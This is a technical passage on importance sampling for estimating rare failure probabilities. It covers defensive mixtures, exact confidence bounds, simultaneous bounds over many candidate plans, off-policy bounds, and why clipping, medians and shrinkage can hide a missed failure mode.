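The simplest way to limit the weights is to take some of the draws from the true distribution. Call these *ordinary draws* and let α be their share. The proposal becomes

q_mix(x) = α · π(x) + (1 − α) · q(x),

and since q_mix(x) is at least α · π(x), no weight can exceed 1/α. With a tenth of the draws ordinary, the largest possible weight is 10.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends this "defensive mixture", usually with a share between 0.1 and 0.5. It loses little accuracy if the original proposal is good. When he estimated a probability of 1% from 40 draws in one example, a share of 0.1 raised the mean squared error by about 10%, and a share of 0.5 nearly doubled it. Plain simulation's mean squared error was 36 times the original proposal's.

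If the original proposal is bad, the ordinary draws limit the damage. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, give a bound on the variance of one draw's contribution, which for a failure probability p is

variance ≤ (1/α) · [p(1 − p) + (1 − α)p²].

For a small p this is about p/α, so the estimate is at least about as precise as plain simulation with αn draws. As *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) notes, the guarantee is strongest at α = 1, which is plain simulation. The safe component can also be a different distribution. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) mixes a proposal learned from data with a fixed distribution that is positive everywhere and has heavy enough tails. As the fixed distribution's share rises, one part of the error bound shrinks and another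 grows.

Mixing in ordinary draws puts a known limit on what a run can miss, but does not by itself correct the typical estimate. In the two-sided example, making a tenth of the 10,000 draws ordinary cuts the true relative error from 9.4 million percent to about 180%. But those 1,000 ordinary draws still miss the lower mode 79% of the time, and the estimate is then about an eighth of the true value, as before.

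Suppose no failure can have a weight above c. A failure mode with true probability m then turns up in each draw with probability at least m/c. Seeing it at least once with 95% confidence takes about

n = c · ln(20)/m

draws, where ln(20) is about 3. For the unsafe plan's second mode, m is 9 × 10⁻⁶:

| Largest possible weight of a failure | Reason for the limit | Draws needed to see the mode |
|---|---|---|
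| 0.09 | A proof that the proposal produces every failure at least 11 times too often | 30,000 |
| 1 | All draws are ordinary | 330,000 |
| 2 | Half of the draws are ordinary | 670,000 |
| 10 | A tenth of the draws are ordinary | 3.3 million |
| No limit | None | No number is enough |

A good proposal saves work only if the analyst can prove it covers every possible failure. Otherwise, a mixture takes more draws than plain simulation to rule out an unknown failure mode, because only its ordinary draws are sure to help. The other draws still help measure the modes the analyst already knows.

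Seeing a mode once is also not enough to estimate its probability to within 10%, which takes about 11 million ordinary draws. But after a single unexpected failure, the analyst knows where to aim the next proposal, which can then measure the mode with far fewer draws.

### What a reliable fresh test costs

In plain simulation, each draw either fails or does not, so the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact upper bound on the failure probability. The bound is the value at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed. It is about 3/n with no failures in n draws and about 17/n with ten.

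Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, recommend this method for software that estimates probabilities by simulating a system. They found that many existing tools instead use intervals based on the normal distribution, which are wrong more often than the stated confidence level allows. The simplest such interval has zero width if a run contains no failures. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* also finds normal-based bounds unreliable for small means and recommends the exact method for yes-or-no losses.

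In the earlier example, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the safe plan has a harm of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose each plan is tested with 3.4 million plain draws and passes if at most ten are failures. The safe plan passes about 92% of the time, a plan above the limit at most 5%, and the unsafe plan practically never. This test corrects both the bias from choosing and the missed mode, but it needs about 280 times as many draws as the original run. At one second per simulation, that would take a single processor 39 days.

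The analyst has to fix the number of draws in advance. Budde and colleagues show that even the Clopper–Pearson interval loses its guarantee if the analyst keeps drawing until the interval is narrow enough. The planner also has to stop after one test or use a stricter confidence level to allow for several.

The count covers all failure modes together, however many there are. Bounding the probability of the most likely unseen mode separately can be harder. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) studies samples in which any number of categories can appear at once. It proves that if the number of possible categories is unlimited, no useful bound for the most likely unseen category can be set before looking at the data. The paper instead sets a bound using an estimate of the categories' total probability.

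### Bounding many plans at once

Instead of testing the winner, a planner can compute bounds for all K candidates that hold together with 95% confidence. Each bound then gets a 5%/K chance of being wrong, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. The bounds cover whichever plan the planner chooses, even if it chooses after seeing all the results. In the formula for the number of draws, ln(20) becomes ln(20K). For a mode of probability 9 × 10⁻⁶ in each plan, this gives:

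| Plans | Ordinary draws per plan | Total draws per plan if a tenth are ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| 10 | 590,000 | 5.9 million |
| 1,000 | 1.1 million | 11 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 million | 19 million |

The number of draws per plan grows slowly as plans are added, but the total amount of computation may grow much faster. If each plan needs its own simulation in every situation, a thousand plans take 1.1 billion simulations. Screening the plans with a few simulations each and then running one reliable fresh test takes far fewer. Simultaneous bounds make more sense when one simulated situation can be scored for many plans with little extra computation. For instance, simulating an earthquake may take hours, while checking a building design against it takes seconds.

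Shared draws can cover a list of plans too long to examine. A plan that fits in 100 bits is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and with 95% confidence, 8 million ordinary draws would show at least one failure for every such plan that has a mode of this size. Plans of 1,000 one-byte characters would need about 620 million draws. These numbers hold however the optimizer searches, because they allow for every plan it could find.

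### One proposal for every plan

Using importance sampling to optimize under a rare-event constraint raises a similar difficulty. The optimizer estimates the failure probability from a fixed set of draws, then searches for the best decision whose estimate satisfies the constraint. This is reliable only if the proposal distribution reduces the variance for every decision the optimizer might reach. Otherwise, the optimizer can choose a decision that satisfies the constraint only because its failure probability was underestimated.

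Some problems allow such a proposal. In a telecommunications network where each user is either active or idle, an overload always means that too many users are active. Sampling each user as active more often therefore makes overloads more likely in the draws under any network design.

In other problems, such as the earlier example, each plan fails when the situation lies far out in that plan's own direction. One remedy is to mix several proposals pointing in different directions. With two uncertain quantities, six proposals are enough to come within 30 degrees of every direction. With 20 quantities, it takes at least 5 million, based on comparing the area each proposal covers with the area of the whole sphere. Each proposal would then get so few draws that importance sampling would keep little of its advantage over plain simulation.

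Including ordinary draws in the sampling mixture meets a weaker form of the requirement in every problem. If they make up a share α of the mixture, the variance for any plan is at most about 1/α times that of plain simulation. This keeps an optimizer from finding a plan whose estimate is arbitrarily bad, but it does not make the estimates better than plain simulation's.

### Bounds for choosing a policy from logs

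A planner that has only logs of past decisions cannot add ordinary draws. For this case, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, give a lower confidence bound on each policy's reward and choose the policy with the highest bound. For harms, the planner would choose the policy with the lowest upper bound.

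Let v̂ be the weighted importance sampling estimate. With probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ, for any x of at least 2, the true value v then satisfies

v ≥ B · (v̂ − ε) − √(x/(2n)),

where any negative quantity counts as zero. The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for the bias of dividing by the sum of the weights, and ε measures how unevenly the weights are spread. Both depend on what the weights could have been as well as on the weights in the logs. Because the logged policy is known, the algorithm can draw new actions from it for each recorded situation and compute their weights. A policy that hardly ever agrees with the logged one gets a large ε and a lower bound of zero. This is an advantage over the sample variance, which can be zero for the same policy.

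In experiments by Kuzborskij and colleagues, the bound was tighter than its main competitors and led to better choices, while choosing by the estimate alone sometimes led to severe losses. The bound is less suitable for rare harms because the theorem assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward, and because its last term shrinks slowly. At 95% confidence, reducing that term to 5 × 10⁻⁶ takes about 74 billion records. The theorem also covers only one policy at a time, so a guarantee for the best of K policies requires adding ln K to x.

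Dividing by the sum of the weights can make estimates of small probabilities less accurate. In Hesterberg's example, it made the mean squared error about 60 times that of the ordinary estimate, and larger than that of plain simulation.

### Clipping and medians of batches

Two common ways to stabilise noisy estimates make underestimation of harm worse. The first, *clipping*, caps large weights, which biases the estimate downwards. This is cautious when estimating a reward, but when estimating a harm it makes a plan look safer than it is.

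Suppose we clip the unsafe plan's weights at 0.01. Each hit on the second mode then adds 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ to the estimate instead of 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the average estimate falls from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A run with one hit now gives an estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, below the safe plans' 2 × 10⁻⁶. With five unsafe and five safe plans, the chance of picking an unsafe one rises from 83% to 99.6%.

The other method splits the draws into batches, averages each batch and reports the median of the averages. This limits the influence of a few extreme draws, but here those draws carry most of the information about harm. If we split the 12,000 draws into five batches of 2,400, each batch has a 21% chance of hitting the second mode. The median reflects the mode only if at least three batches hit it, so it misses the mode in 93% of runs, while the ordinary average misses it in 30%. Reporting the highest batch average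 instead would err towards caution but still miss the mode in the same 30% of runs.

### Shrinkage and corrections for the winner's curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Berman and colleagues test a version that takes the prior from the data, by moving each estimate towards the average of all the estimates:

corrected estimate = a · p̂ + (1 − a) · (average estimate), with a = s²/(s² + e²).

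Here s is the spread of the true values and e is the standard error of the estimate. The adjustment moves noisy estimates a long way and precise ones hardly at all. It works well if the standard errors are right and the true values plausibly come from a common distribution.

With five unsafe and five safe plans, the true average is 6 × 10⁻⁶ and the spread is 4 × 10⁻⁶. Even if the analyst knows both numbers, the estimate for an unsafe plan with one hit moves from 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ down to 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, further from the truth, because its standard error is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate for an unsafe plan with no hits is 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of 2%, so it barely changes and remains the lowest.

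Shrinkage can do better if all ten plans are unsafe. Roughly half the time, the estimates vary no more than expected from their standard errors. Shrinkage then treats the plans as equally harmful and moves every estimate to the common average, which is close to the truth. This works because some runs hit the second mode and so provide information about the runs that missed it. If no run hits the mode, the average is as wrong as the individual estimates.

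Other corrections also rely on the variation within the data. The bootstrap resamples the run's results to estimate how much the winner benefits from chance, but it cannot produce a failure that the run does not contain. Conditional inference, which Berman and colleagues also compare, assumes normally distributed estimates and adjusts for the fact that one of them won. If an unsafe plan with a missed mode beats a safe plan by 10⁻⁶, its lead is more than 20 standard errors, so the method corrects almost nothing. The correction by Iyengar and colleagues uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates the effect of small, smooth errors in the data. A missed mode is a different kind of error because it leaves no trace in the data.

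These methods are still useful for ordinary noise. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments comparing two treatments with normally distributed outcomes. Repeatedly splitting the data worked best when the treatments were similar, and the uncorrected estimate did when they differed greatly. The uncorrected estimate was also best for picking the better treatment, since most of the corrections aim to predict how well the winner will do, not to change which one wins.

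A prior can allow for modes that nobody has seen, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. Suppose an analyst believes that a plan has a 10% chance of containing a hidden mode with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶. If the proposal would reach such a mode once in 10,000 draws, a run of 12,000 draws without a hit lowers that chance to 3.2%. If it would reach the mode only once in 100 million draws, the chance stays at 10%. In that case, the analyst adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ to the plan's estimated harm, while a colleague who started from 1% adds 9 × 10⁻⁸, and the run can't settle their disagreement.
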